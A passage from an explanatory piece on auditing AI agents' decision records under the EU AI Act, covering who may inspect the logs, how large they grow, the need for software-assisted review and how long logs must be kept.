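Several people could check the records. The café owner should be able to see her own file, and a court could order the office to produce it. Internal auditors could look for patterns across many files, though they work for the organisation they are checking. Gardhouse and colleagues write that the AI Act will allow regulators to demand documents and data, inspect premises without notice and, under certain conditions, examine source code.

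Auditors will have far more to read than they can manage. If each decision produces one megabyte of text, an agent that decides 2,000 cases an hour creates two gigabytes an hour, which is cheap to store. But a megabyte is roughly 170,000 words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 11 hours. Auditors will have to search the records with software, preferably running on a different model from the agent's, and read samples themselves.

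Operators also have to keep the records long enough. The AI Act will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The tribunal decided Moffatt's case 15 months after the chatbot gave its answer, which is longer than that minimum.
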